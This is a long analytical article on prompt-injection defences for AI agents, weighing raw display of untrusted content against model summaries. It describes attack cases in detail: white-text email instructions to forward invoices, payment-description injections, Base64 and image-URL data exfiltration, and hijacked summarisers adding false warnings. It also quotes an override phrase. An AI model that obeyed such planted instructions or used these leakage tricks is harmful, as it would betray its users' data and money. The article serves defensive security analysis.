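# Showing untrusted content to people instead of AI models, and the review burden this creates

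## What it means to show untrusted content to a person instead of a model

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to act for a user, for example by searching a mailbox, opening a web page, editing a file or making a payment. Much of what it handles is untrusted content, which is any text or data that an outsider could have written or altered, such as an email, a web page, a file or the output of a tool. An attacker can place instructions in this content, and a model that reads them may carry them out. Most defences either train the model to ignore such instructions or limit what it can do after reading them. Some designs are more drastic and never give the model the content. Instead, the software shows it unchanged on the user's screen (raw display), and the user decides what to do. This stops an attacker from reaching the model through that content, but the user has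 more to read and must spot anything false in it.

### How a tool's output reaches the model

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, puts it. The developer supplies a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. From there the process is a loop:

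1. The software sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs (a mail search for a supplier's name, say).
3. The software runs the tool.
4. The software sends the model the conversation so far with the tool's output, the tool result, added at the end.
5. The model either calls another tool or writes its answer.

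Step 4 is the one that matters for security. In Anthropic's interface, the tool result is sent in a message with the "user" role, the same role as the person's own requests, but a label marks the block as a tool result. Cruder systems omit the label. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a version that fits in a few dozen lines of code. The program scans the model's output for a line such as "action:search_email", runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt.

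A developer who runs the tools can also interrupt the loop at step 4 and hold back the result. This is mostly impossible with tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, because the model has normally read the result before the developer's software receives anything.

### Why an outsider's text can act as an instruction

Once the tool result is in the conversation, the model receives it as part of one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can fix the structure of a command before adding the customer's data, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which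 the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the CV for interview, and the model receives both the recruiter's and the applicant's instructions in the same form.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content so that a model reading it follows them instead of the user's request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses "indirect" only for attacks in which the attacker never interacts with the model and just plants text where an agent will later fetch it. Showing the raw content to a person instead of a model is meant to stop these attacks. The planted text can be in something as ordinary as a bank payment. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending €0.02 to a test customer of a Dutch bank, with an injection in the payment's description field. When the customer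 asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the description went to the model with the rest of the records.

Injections often fail. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, planted them in simulated tasks for a small open model with no defence. The attacks succeeded in 58% of cases in a workplace-chat setting, 19% in a banking setting and none in an office setting with tasks such as summarising a day's appointments. The researchers' explanation is that the agent was already sending messages or money in the chat and banking tasks, so it could add the injected action, while on read-only tasks it simply answered the question. Leading models now resist much better. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus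 4.8. Some attacks still succeed, though, and an attacker can easily send more emails.

### How text turns into damage

When a model follows a planted instruction, it only produces more text. A model told to delete the user's mail, for example, can't do so without a tool for deleting mail. Theft or damage requires a consequential action, which is a step that changes something or sends data out, such as a payment, a deletion or an email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole approach on making it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once an agent has taken it in. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents take one such action, sending cryptocurrency.

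Some actions that send data out are easy to miss. Willison gives the example of an image whose web address contains the user's private data in encoded form. When the user's software requests that address to display the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. An assistant that cannot send email can still leak a mailbox this way if it is allowed to show images from any site.

The person who reads the content may also be the one who acts on it. In the Bunq test, the injection made the assistant deliver a phishing message, which the customer would read inside the bank's own app and might well obey. The assistant did not have to move any money. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on the agent's tools do not prevent this kind of harm.

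### The supplier's email

Suppose a user tells an assistant to deal with the latest email from a supplier. The email is actually from a fraudster and contains two attacks. In the visible text, the fraudster asks for payment of an £8,200 invoice and gives new bank details, which are false. Below that, in white letters on a white background, the fraudster instructs any AI model that reads the message to forward the past year's invoices to an outside address and leave this out of the summary.

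In an ordinary agent, the model calls the mail tool and the software returns the whole email, including the white letters. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it calls the send-mail tool with the invoices attached. The software runs that call like any other because a tool call includes no record of which sentence led to it.

Suppose instead that the model ignores the hidden text but the false bank details remain. They are a false statement in an email that the user asked the assistant to deal with, not an injection, and paying the new account looks like doing what the user wanted. A more cautious agent might stop and ask whether to pay £8,200 to the supplier's new account. Whether the fraud works then depends on how the user responds.

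Criminals already send emails that contain both a lure for the person and hidden instructions for the person's AI assistant, according to research by the security company Barracuda described in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). In one invoice email, the hidden text told the assistant to add a fake priority item about new payment details to its summary, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker.

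It is less clear how common such emails are. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they had seen in real attacks were meant to get AI security filters to return a harmless verdict, not to steer an assistant. In October, their company, Sublime Security, published a report on an invoice-fraud campaign that used injections aimed at email agents.

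There is far more evidence for the half of the example aimed at the person. Microsoft (2026) describes one campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executive of each target company and asked its accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a fabricated invoice and a forwarded email thread. According to the Australian cyber agency's advice in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, small businesses are frequent targets of scams involving changed bank details because they often approve payments based on an email without checking independently.

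### Planner model, quarantined model and controller

Willison's 2023 proposal splits the ordinary agent into parts, and most later designs use a similar split. The planner model (Willison calls it "privileged") takes the user's request and chooses which tools to call. It reads only input from trusted sources, which in practice means the user.

The quarantined model may read untrusted content but has no tools. Willison advises expecting it to "go rogue at any moment" and making sure it can do little harm when it does.

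The controller is ordinary software with no language model. It runs the tools, stores each result under a name such as $VAR1, and shows results to the user. The planner model can have the controller display $VAR1 without ever receiving the text stored under that name.

In raw display, the controller fetches the supplier's email and shows it to the user without passing it through the quarantined model. The white text then has no model to influence, but the false bank details still reach the user unchanged. The assistant also becomes less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a database assistant that never receives its query results can no longer judge whether they answer the user's question.

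### Reader, endorser, approver

Designs that involve a person in security give that person one of three jobs. One is the reader, who sees the content and acts on it. Under raw display, the user is a reader who opens the supplier's email and decides whether to pay.

An endorser declares that a piece of untrusted content may be treated as trusted, after which the planner model may read it. Before endorsing the supplier's email, the endorser has to rule out instructions that would work on a model, including some that never appear on a normal screen. Barracuda lists HTML comments, invisible text and zero-width characters among the places where instructions can be hidden. The endorser also has to check the account number, because the planner model will treat that as trusted too.

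An approver decides whether to permit one proposed action. For example, a person answers yes or no to a prompt about paying £8,200 to a certain account, perhaps without having seen the email at all. (Narisetty and colleagues write of users who "endorse the action", which is approval as defined here.) Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant that needs approval before it sends, moves or deletes anything. They expect a vigilant user to stop many attacks, such as an email to the wrong recipient, but even a vigilant user could miss private data that an injection had encoded in a draft reply with non-printing characters. They add that checking would be much harder through a voice interface than on a desktop screen.

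Studies of people who approve an AI agent's actions do not automatically apply to people who read untrusted content, or the reverse. Willison predicts that users will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry about tired people approving unsafe actions. Both predictions are about approvers, who face a stream of similar short questions. Readers instead face varied emails that somebody wrote to be convincing, and they usually have their own reasons to read them. Habituation (attention to a message weakens as it keeps returning), automation bias (people follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence) and the prevalence effect (people miss more targets when targets are rare) are known causes of error, but their strength may well differ between the two jobs. It therefore takes a further argument to apply an experiment on people who approve a coding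 agent's commands to someone reading a supplier's email.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates measure how well a person does any of these jobs. The hit rate is the share of malicious items the person catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items the person wrongly flags.

In an invented example, a user reads 1,000 supplier emails in a year, 10 of which contain false bank details. The user flags 8 of those 10, a hit rate of 80%, and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Only 8 of the 107 flagged emails, about 7%, are fraudulent. The user misses the other two fraudulent emails.

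Either rate alone can be misleading. Someone who flags every email has a perfect hit rate but is useless as a reviewer, because their false-alarm rate is also 100%. The two rates also leave out the review load, which is how many items a person must judge and how long this takes. At 30 seconds an email, the user in the example spends more than eight hours a year reading, not counting the 107 phone calls to suppliers.

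The items a person judges depend on the person's job. A reader judges whether pieces of content are true, and an endorser must also judge whether they are safe for a model. An approver judges proposed actions, and the hit rate is the share of harmful actions the approver refuses. An 80% hit rate therefore measures a different ability in an approver than in a reader.

### Four positions

Supporters of raw display would keep tool output away from the model altogether, because instructions a model never reads cannot hijack it. Critics answer that the attack then targets the person, who has more to read and must spot things like false bank details. Others would let models read and screen untrusted content, arguing that the best models now resist most injections and do not tire. A final group would leave most decisions to fixed rules in ordinary software, such as allowing payments only to accounts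 already on file, and involve a person only when the rules cannot decide.

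## The case for keeping tool output away from the model

Supporters of raw display start from the view that nobody can yet build a language model that reliably ignores instructions in the text it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to adversarial examples in computer vision, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Those have remained an open problem for more than a decade. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on the current kind of language model, so they ask which narrower agents people can build safely. In a review of their paper, Willison writes that once a model has read an attacker's text, he would assume that the attacker controls everything it does next, including its tool calls.

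Better models only partly solve this problem. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a defence that stops 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. If each email had an independent 1% chance of hijacking an assistant, an attacker who sent 100 emails would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Under the same assumption, the success rate that The Decoder reported for Opus 5 gives about a 13% chance over 100 emails. These figures probably overstate the attacker's chances, since a model that resists a trick once will tend to resist it again, but the risk is still above zero and grows with the number of emails.

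If the model never receives the emails, an attacker cannot hijack it through them, however vulnerable it is to prompt injection. This also improves privacy, because many assistants run on a model company's servers. If the planner model reads only the user's requests, the assistant doesn't send the contents of the user's mailbox to those servers.

### The action-selector pattern

The simplest design of this kind is what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern. The model translates the user's request into one or more predefined tool calls, and none of the tools' output goes back to the model. They compare it to a "switch" statement, the programming construct that picks one of several fixed branches. Some actions can have blanks for the model to fill in, such as the product name in a fixed database query. A shop's customer service assistant might have three actions: fetch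 a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings.

Suppose an email assistant has an action for showing the latest email from a given sender. The user asks to see a supplier's latest email, which contains white text asking for last year's invoices. The model picks the action and fills in the supplier's name, the controller fetches the email, and the email appears on the user's screen. The white text has no effect because the model finished its work before the controller fetched the email.

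Let *u* be everything the user has typed and *c* the untrusted content. An ordinary agent chooses its next action from both, *a* = *f*(*u*, *c*), so an attacker who writes *c* has some influence over *a*. An action selector chooses from *u* alone, *a* = *f*(*u*), so swapping a harmless email for a malicious one does not change the action (or, if the model picks at random among likely answers, the odds of each action). This holds for any *f*, which is why Beurer-Kellner and colleagues can call an action-selecting file assistant "trivially immune" to prompt injection without testing any model.

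The argument depends on two conditions. First, the controller must keep *c* away from the model in every form, even an error message that quotes a file name, since an outsider may have chosen the name. Second, the user's requests must not contain *c*. A user who pastes part of an email into the next request gives the attacker another way to reach the model, which is part of the case against raw display.

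Even when both conditions hold, the argument covers only which action the model picks. An attacker can still influence what the action does when it runs. For example, "Show the latest email from the supplier" shows whichever email the mail software files under the supplier's name, so a fraudster who imitates the supplier well enough can get their own email shown instead.

The pattern also limits what the assistant can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a request to find all tax-related PDF files and move them into a folder. A normal agent would open the files and judge which ones concern tax. An action selector can only run commands that a developer wrote in advance, so most of the work goes into designing those commands, and the user loses most of the benefit of searching with a language model.

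### Willison's two models

Willison's 2023 design gives up less, because a model still reads the content. In Willison's worked example the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner model.
2. The planner model calls the tool that fetches the latest email and names the result $VAR1.
3. The controller runs the tool and stores the email under that name.
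4. The planner model asks for the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's actual text into that prompt, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
6. The controller tells the planner model that the summary is finished, and nothing more.
7. The planner model asks the controller to display "Your latest email, summarized:" followed by $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text on the user's screen.

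To show the raw email, the planner model would have $VAR1 displayed right after step 3, without using the quarantined model. The two versions are nearly the same to the planner model, but $VAR1 shows the user the email itself, while $VAR2 is a summary written by a model that has read the white text. That model can't forward any invoices, but it can leave the hidden instruction out of the summary, as the fraudster asked, or describe the new bank details as already confirmed.

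In the Bunq test, if the app had simply listed the transactions, the customer would have seen a tiny payment with a strange description instead of a phishing message from the bank's own assistant. Text written to steer a model can look odd to a person, and showing the raw text at least gives the person a chance to notice.

A hijacked quarantined model could leak private data by putting it in an image address in its summary, so Willison bars any model that might mix untrusted content with private data from producing outbound links or images. An email shown unchanged can also contain images, but the attacker wrote their addresses before sending it and so couldn't include anything from the user's mailbox. Loading such an image may tell the attacker that the user opened the email, which is much less serious.

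Willison lets an answer pass from the quarantined model to the planner model only if ordinary software can verify it. For example, if the quarantined model sorts emails into "invoice", "complaint" and "other", the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of these words before passing it on. An attacker can still cause a wrong label but can't get any other text through to the planner.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the design, which Willison describes in the 2025 article. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. Every step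 then runs as planned and the document goes to the attacker. In the notation above, the choice of tools is still *f*(*u*), but the value that fills one of the blanks comes from *c*. (DeepMind's own system, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and applies rules to it, an approach closer to the fourth position.)

Under raw display, the controller would show the notes to the user, who would find Bob's address and type it in. This removes the model that the attacker hijacked. It doesn't help if the attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with a false one, because the user may well copy it.

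### Résumés, leaflets and database queries

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten kinds of assistant. Some of the designs show people the material itself instead of a model's account of it. In these case studies, the researchers reasoned about designs but did not measure how well people read the material or made approval decisions.

In one example, a recruiter asks for the best candidates for a job, and some applicants have hidden instructions in their résumés, such as a command to name them the best candidate or to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company. In one design, the model reads only the recruiter's request and the job requirements and turns them into search queries. Search software then scores every résumé by its similarity to the queries and shows the recruiter the closest matches in full. The scoring may use a neural network, but one that outputs numbers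 and cannot follow instructions, so the command to ignore rival candidates has no effect.

An applicant can still rise in the ranking by filling a résumé with phrases from the job advertisement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues seem fairly unconcerned about this, because a particularly good-looking résumé would have the same effect. They note that a malicious résumé can't otherwise affect how the others rank. It can't change their scores, but if the recruiter sees only the top ten, every résumé that climbs into the ten pushes another one out, and the recruiter won't know which applicant was dropped.

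They also offer an optional step in which a model summarises the top candidates, which brings back the risk of prompt injection. The model reads fewer résumés, but the job advertisement is public, so an attacker can tailor a résumé to reach the top ten, where the model will read it.

The medicine leaflets are a weaker precedent for raw display than they appear, because the model still reads them. In one design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the model finds the relevant parts of the official leaflet and the software displays only those passages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that leaflets are trustworthy because the industry is heavily regulated. The attacker they consider is a user who tries to provoke an answer that the law forbids, such as medical advice that isn't in the leaflet. Showing passages word for word guarantees that the text comes from the leaflet,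 provided that software copies it and the model doesn't retype it. But a manipulated model could still leave out a passage, such as, in their example, a warning about who should not take the drug.

If a developer used the same design for emails, the model choosing the passages would be reading untrusted content, and an injected instruction could lead it to skip the sentence that reveals the fraud. The user would see only genuine quotations and could still be misled. Showing the whole email avoids this but gives the user more to read.

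The third case is an assistant that answers questions from company databases, such as whether product A or product B has the better sales outlook. The ordinary version writes a query, checks the result, and revises the query until the result seems right. Anyone who can change a record in the database can put an injection there. In the secure version, the model writes the query and code to analyse and chart the results. The software runs both and shows the user the chart without letting any model see the data.

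Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that the assistant is still basically useful, since it can write one query and chart the results. But it can't see those results, so it can't use them to correct the query. Suppose the query asks for sales marked "closed" while the database has them as "Closed". An ordinary agent would see that no rows came back and try again. The secure version shows the user an empty chart, and a user who doesn't know the database may conclude that there were no sales. A partly wrong query is worse, because the chart will look fine. The researchers suggest asking the user for feedback on the quality of the answer, which makes the user responsible for a check that the model used to do.

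None of these designs checks whether the content is true. An applicant can invent a degree, a dishonest employee can add false sales to the database, and the supplier's email still gives the fraudster's account number. Supporters can fairly reply that prompt injection defences were never meant to solve this, and that people received false invoices long before they had AI assistants. But the guarantee covers only hijacking of the model.

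### Marking a tool result for the user only

A developer who runs the tools can build raw display by having the controller show a returned email on the screen and give the model only a fixed phrase such as "Displayed to the user". Several products and standards also let developers mark a result as meant for the user, but most of these markings are only suggestions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications, or clients, to servers, the programs that offer tools. Under its current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server can label each item in a tool result with its intended audience: the user, the assistant or both. One of the specification's examples is an image labelled for the user alone. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes such labels as "hints to clients", which a client can use to filter content. The specification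 marks its obligations with MUST or SHOULD, and none of them requires a client to keep a user-only item from the model. It does state that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call.

The server also writes the audience label, and the server may be hostile. MCP has separate labels for what a tool does, such as whether it only reads data, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns clients not to trust these unless they trust the server. The same caution makes sense for the audience label, since a hostile server could address its text to the assistant. To get a guarantee, a client has to ignore the label and apply its own rule, such as never giving the planner model anything from the mailbox. Contributors to the protocol have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, but Model Context Protocol still lists the proposal as a draft.

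Under the specification, clients SHOULD pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call. This advice conflicts with raw display, because an error message might quote a file name chosen by an attacker.

ChatGPT has a stronger separation. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, a guide for developers who build small interfaces that appear inside a chat, a tool result can have three fields. ChatGPT gives "content" and "structuredContent" to both the model and the interface, and "_meta" to the interface alone. A mail tool could therefore put the supplier's email in "_meta" and the words "Displayed one email" in "content". OpenAI's software withholds the email from the model, so the developer isn't relying on a hint. However, the interface can post a message into the chat or, as OpenAI also documents, update the model's context, so a badly written interface could still send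 the email to the model.

Security doesn't seem to be the main purpose of these fields. Model Context Protocol's stated reason for separating the model's text from the interface's data is to avoid "bloating the model's context", which may be why applications handle the fields so differently. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey, is based on the source code of 19 open-source clients. When a result had both "content" and "structuredContent", ten clients gave the model only "content", four gave it only "structuredContent", and five gave it both.

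Nine of the 19 clients, and ChatGPT, pass "structuredContent" to the model even when "content" is present. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises that the model doesn't see "structuredContent" in this case, so a developer who followed that advice and put untrusted emails there would expose the model to them in these clients. Some of the clients that forward both fields convert the whole result into text, which would probably include "_meta" too.

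The code editor Cursor has the opposite fault. In *MCP Apps*, a bug report on the company's forum, a developer reports that Cursor removes "_meta" before the interface receives it, although Claude Desktop and VS Code deliver it. This hides the email from the user as well as the model. The obvious workaround is to move the email to one of the other two fields, but that may give it to the model.

LangChain, a software library for building agents, has two features that look suitable for keeping tool output away from the model. One is the artifact, an extra part of a tool's result that LangChain's *artifact* reference page defines as "not meant to be sent to the model". The other is return_direct, a setting that returns the tool's result straight to the user. A forum reply recommended it when mthekid, in *Langchain create_agent with tools parameter*, asked how to stop the model from being called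 again after each tool.

The `return_direct` setting is less reliable in agents with a custom structure. In *How to use return_direct=True correctly in tools*, rasoul111000 found that the model still wrote a reply after a tool with this setting had run. The suggested fix was to end the agent's run as soon as the tool finished. This prevents the immediate reply, but the code in the answer still adds the tool's output to the list of messages sent to the model on every call. If an application keeps that list for the user's next question, as chat applications usually do, the model reads the email one turn later. For raw display, a developer would have to keep the email out of the list altogether, for example by making it an artifact.

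In 2023, Willison called his own two-model design "pretty bad", partly because a single later feature that let untrusted text reach the planner model would undo all the work of keeping it out. Raw display has fewer parts but the same weakness.

### What the user loses

Raw display places little burden on users who wanted to see the content anyway, such as a list of transactions or a particular email. The burden is much greater when the request depends on understanding the content, because the user now has to interpret it.

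A model that cannot see tool output cannot answer follow-up questions about it. After reading the supplier's email, the user might ask whether the account number matches the one on last year's invoice. The planner model has seen neither document, so at most it can offer to display the invoice as well. It may also make up an answer. Glama's *ChatGPT Widget Implementation Guide* recommends adding a warning to each result telling the model that it cannot see the titles, sources or content on the user's screen, because it may otherwise guess at them. The warning is only an instruction, so the model may not always follow it.

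The assistant also can't make plans that depend on what it would have read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to handle requests such as replying to an email with the information the sender is asking for, based on the user's recent emails. An assistant that can't see the email doesn't know what the sender wants or which other emails to look for. For the same reason, it can't carry out Willison's own example of what people want from an assistant, which is to update a to-do list with the action items from a colleague's latest email. The user has to read the email and dictate the items, and by then it may be quicker to type them into the list.

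Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that separating the plan from the content would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since untrusted emails should rarely determine which actions it takes or in what order. This seems right for the designs they consider, in which a quarantined model still reads the emails and fills in the details. The argument doesn't apply to raw display, where no model can fill in those details.

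Finally, raw display gives the user more to read. When a user asks about the current status of a project, an ordinary assistant searches the recent emails and writes a paragraph. Under raw display, the assistant can only show the emails. If there are 20 emails and each takes 30 seconds to read, the user spends ten minutes on a question that the paragraph would have answered in a few seconds. The user also has to judge whether each email is genuine.

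## The case that the attack moves to the person reading

Critics of raw display accept that it keeps an attacker from hijacking the model through an email, but they object that the attacker can write the email to deceive the user instead. Willison made this objection to his own two-model design in 2023. The design trusts whatever the user types, so an attacker can get around it by tricking the user. Such tricks, known as social engineering, depend on convincing language, which Willison describes as the core competency of any language model.

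An attacker can use untrusted content to reach the user in three ways. The content can deceive the user about the world. It can get the user to carry data out of the system or paste text back into it. It can also include links, images or invisible characters that cause problems on the screen itself.

### Deceiving the reader

Keeping the supplier's email away from the model doesn't remove the false bank details. The user sees a plausible invoice from a familiar name and has to notice that one number is wrong. Web pages can deceive people in the same way. *SusBench* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted manipulative pop-ups and offers on shopping sites, and 25 of 29 people believed these were the sites' own.

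Asking for approval doesn't remove this problem. Some tasks require untrusted content to trigger a consequential action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. Narisetty and colleagues note that designs such as CaMeL then ask the user for permission, which lets the attacker target the user's judgement. An approver who sees only a question about paying £8,200 to a certain account may have even less information than someone who reads the whole email.

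### Carrying data out and pasting text in

Willison describes how an attacker could trick a user into leaking their own data. A hidden instruction makes the model convert everything in its prompt to Base64, a standard way to encode data as a string of letters and digits. The model then tells the user to paste the string into a certain website to get a fun picture of a monkey. The user can't read the string and doesn't know that it contains their emails. Banning links and images in the model's output doesn't prevent this, because the user sends the data themselves.

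This attack is much weaker under raw display. No model sees both the attacker's instruction and the user's private data, so no model can prepare the string. The fraudster has to ask for the data openly, perhaps by requesting copies of last year's invoices for an audit. Some people will send them, but they will know what they are sending.

Raw display also makes users more likely to make the opposite mistake of pasting untrusted text into the chat. Suppose the user wants help with the supplier's email, such as a translation or a draft reply. The planner model hasn't seen the email, so the user will naturally copy it into the chat. The planner then reads the fraudster's text with all its tools available. This may be worse than using an ordinary agent, which would at least have received the email labeled as a tool result, whereas pasted text arrives as the user's own words.

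The user may not see everything they paste. Someone who copies a whole email will usually also copy any white text hidden against the white background, so a careful reader who found nothing suspicious can still pass a prompt injection to the model.

Designs that track where data came from have the same weakness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks consequential actions that untrusted data could have influenced. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted. If the user pastes in the supplier's email, FIDES therefore labels the email as trusted and permits actions it should block.

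Google warns customers of its Workspace office software that an attacker can share malicious content with a user, who then unintentionally includes it in a prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks a shop's customer into giving the shop's chatbot a malicious prompt, which makes the chatbot look up the customer's data and put it in a link or an image address. They suggest deleting the prompt once the model has turned it into a database query, so that the prompt can't influence how the model presents the results. This works for a simple lookup, but if a user pastes in an email and asks for a reply, the model has to read the email while writing the reply.

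Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, criticise CaMeL for trusting the user's first message. They propose screening that message for disreputable links and phrases such as "ignore all previous". They also cite tests in which such filters blocked fewer than 30% of new attacks, so the screen would probably stop only careless attackers.

### Links, images and invisible characters

Some content is risky to display. For example, a link in the supplier's email can lead to a fake login page. Mail programs often block remote images, and many warn about suspicious links. A developer who builds a new email viewer has to add these protections again. Showing only plain text is safer, though a user can still copy a web address into a browser.

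Even plain text can mislead. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character, includes characters with no width and others that reverse the direction of the text. An attacker can reverse part of a program's file name to make it look like a harmless document. Many coding agents run in a terminal, a text window in which certain control characters move the cursor or erase lines. If the controller prints a tool's output there exactly as received, the output could overwrite an earlier warning. A safe display therefore has to remove some characters or make them visible.

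### When a summary is worse than the email

Willison's two-model design lets the quarantined model summarise the email for the user. If an injection hijacks this model, the summary can be more dangerous to the reader than the email.

One reason is that the model may have private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model can't call tools but still has any sensitive data it received for the task, and an attacker can control what it writes. Suppose the user asks whether the supplier's bank details match last year's invoice. The controller gives the quarantined model both documents, and the white text contains an instruction to report a match. The user then reads that the account number matches the one on the invoice they paid on 14 March. The fraudster has never seen that invoice and couldn't have put its date in the email.

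The summary also appears in the assistant's voice. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a researcher hid an instruction to Google's Gemini assistant in an email, for instance as white text on a white background. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a false security warning that seemed to come from Google. A person who read only the original email would not have seen the warning, and so would have been safe from this attack.

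Google responded that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and had blocked phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Google also said that year that nobody had used the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. Criminals have since tried the same thing, as shown by Barracuda's invoice email, which contained hidden text about new payment details.

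People may find it hard to tell that a model is compromised. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), 15 people tried what they believed was a new cybersecurity chatbot, which sometimes gave bad advice. The participants did not easily recognise the problem, especially when the subject was unfamiliar and the errors were subtle. The experiment was small and measured trust in a chatbot's advice, not how people handle approvals or read raw content.

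No experiment seems to have compared people who read raw content with people who read a model's summary of it. For a fraudulent email containing an injection, such an experiment would need to measure four probabilities. Let *h* be the chance that the injection hijacks the summariser, *s* the chance that a hijacked summary fools the user, *t* the chance that an honest summary fools the user, and *r* the chance that the raw email fools the user. The user's risk from reading the summary is then *hs* + (1 − *h*)*t*, compared with *r* from reading the raw email.

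Suppose a hijacked summary fools 90% of readers, while an honest summary and the raw email each fool 20%. If the injection works half the time, summaries fool 55% of readers, and showing the raw email is far safer. If it works 2% of the time, summaries fool about 21%, almost the same as the raw email. With a model that resists most injections, which option is safer depends mainly on whether an honest summary makes people more or less careful than the original. An honest summary might leave out odd wording that would have revealed the fraud, or it might include a note that the bank details are new.

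### Harms that pass from text to text

Many security designs don't try to prevent attacks that mislead the reader. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers at Google DeepMind (2025) list text-to-text harms as a non-goal. In such an attack, malicious text causes the agent to produce misleading text, such as a false summary of a document or an instruction to the user, but the agent takes no forbidden action.

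The exclusion is understandable because CaMeL applies its rules when the agent calls a tool, and a rule can check whether a payment goes to an approved account much more easily than whether a paragraph is misleading. But the user may act on a misleading paragraph. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a line that imitates a system message and asks for the file to be forwarded to an outside address. An assistant that summarises the PDF might repeat the request, and the user might forward the file. Tallam and Miller recommend having a model check every output for such content, which would bring back the kind of fallible detection that CaMeL avoids.

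*AgentSentry* (2026) includes a case from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks while attackers plant injections in the data. A user planning a trip to Paris and London asks an agent to find the highest-rated hotels within a budget, and the attacker has planted an instruction in the hotel reviews. The agent makes the tool calls expected for this task, so a rule that checks tool calls would not detect the attack. The attack appears only in the agent's final answer, which urges the user to visit a particular hotel.

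This affects how to read the security results of such systems. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that stores tool results in variables and never reads untrusted text. The AgentDojo benchmark still counted 12 successful attacks against it, all in the travel tasks, but the researchers found none when they checked by hand. They give three main reasons for such differences: AgentDojo sometimes counted an action that the security rules had blocked, the rules permitted some of the actions, and some attacks changed only text. The researchers had switched off the security rules in this test, so the 12 attacks probably changed only text.

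Since the planner never read the planted text, the software may have copied it from a variable into the answer, which would be close to what raw display does on purpose. The number of successful attacks against the planner is then either 12 or zero, depending on whether text that reaches the user counts as harm. Anyone deciding between raw display and another design has to count it. Narisetty and colleagues expect the gap to grow as agents produce more text that people act on.

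### How often crafted emails fool people

Phishing research gives the best indication of how well readers cope, though it measures people reading ordinary email, which is close to reading raw content, rather than people approving an agent's actions. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. About once a month, the organisation sent each employee one of ten simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicked the link failed. Researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups each received a different kind of training whenever they failed, and the fifth saw only an error page.

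The failure rate depended heavily on the email. In a message about their Outlook password, 1.8% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 30.8% in one about the vacation policy. The average across all the emails was about 13%. In the first month 9.7% of employees failed, and by the eighth month 56% had failed at least once. That is close to the roughly 64% expected if every employee had been equally likely to click, so the failures were not confined to a small gullible group. Ho and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough time could probably fool a large fraction of an organisation's staff.

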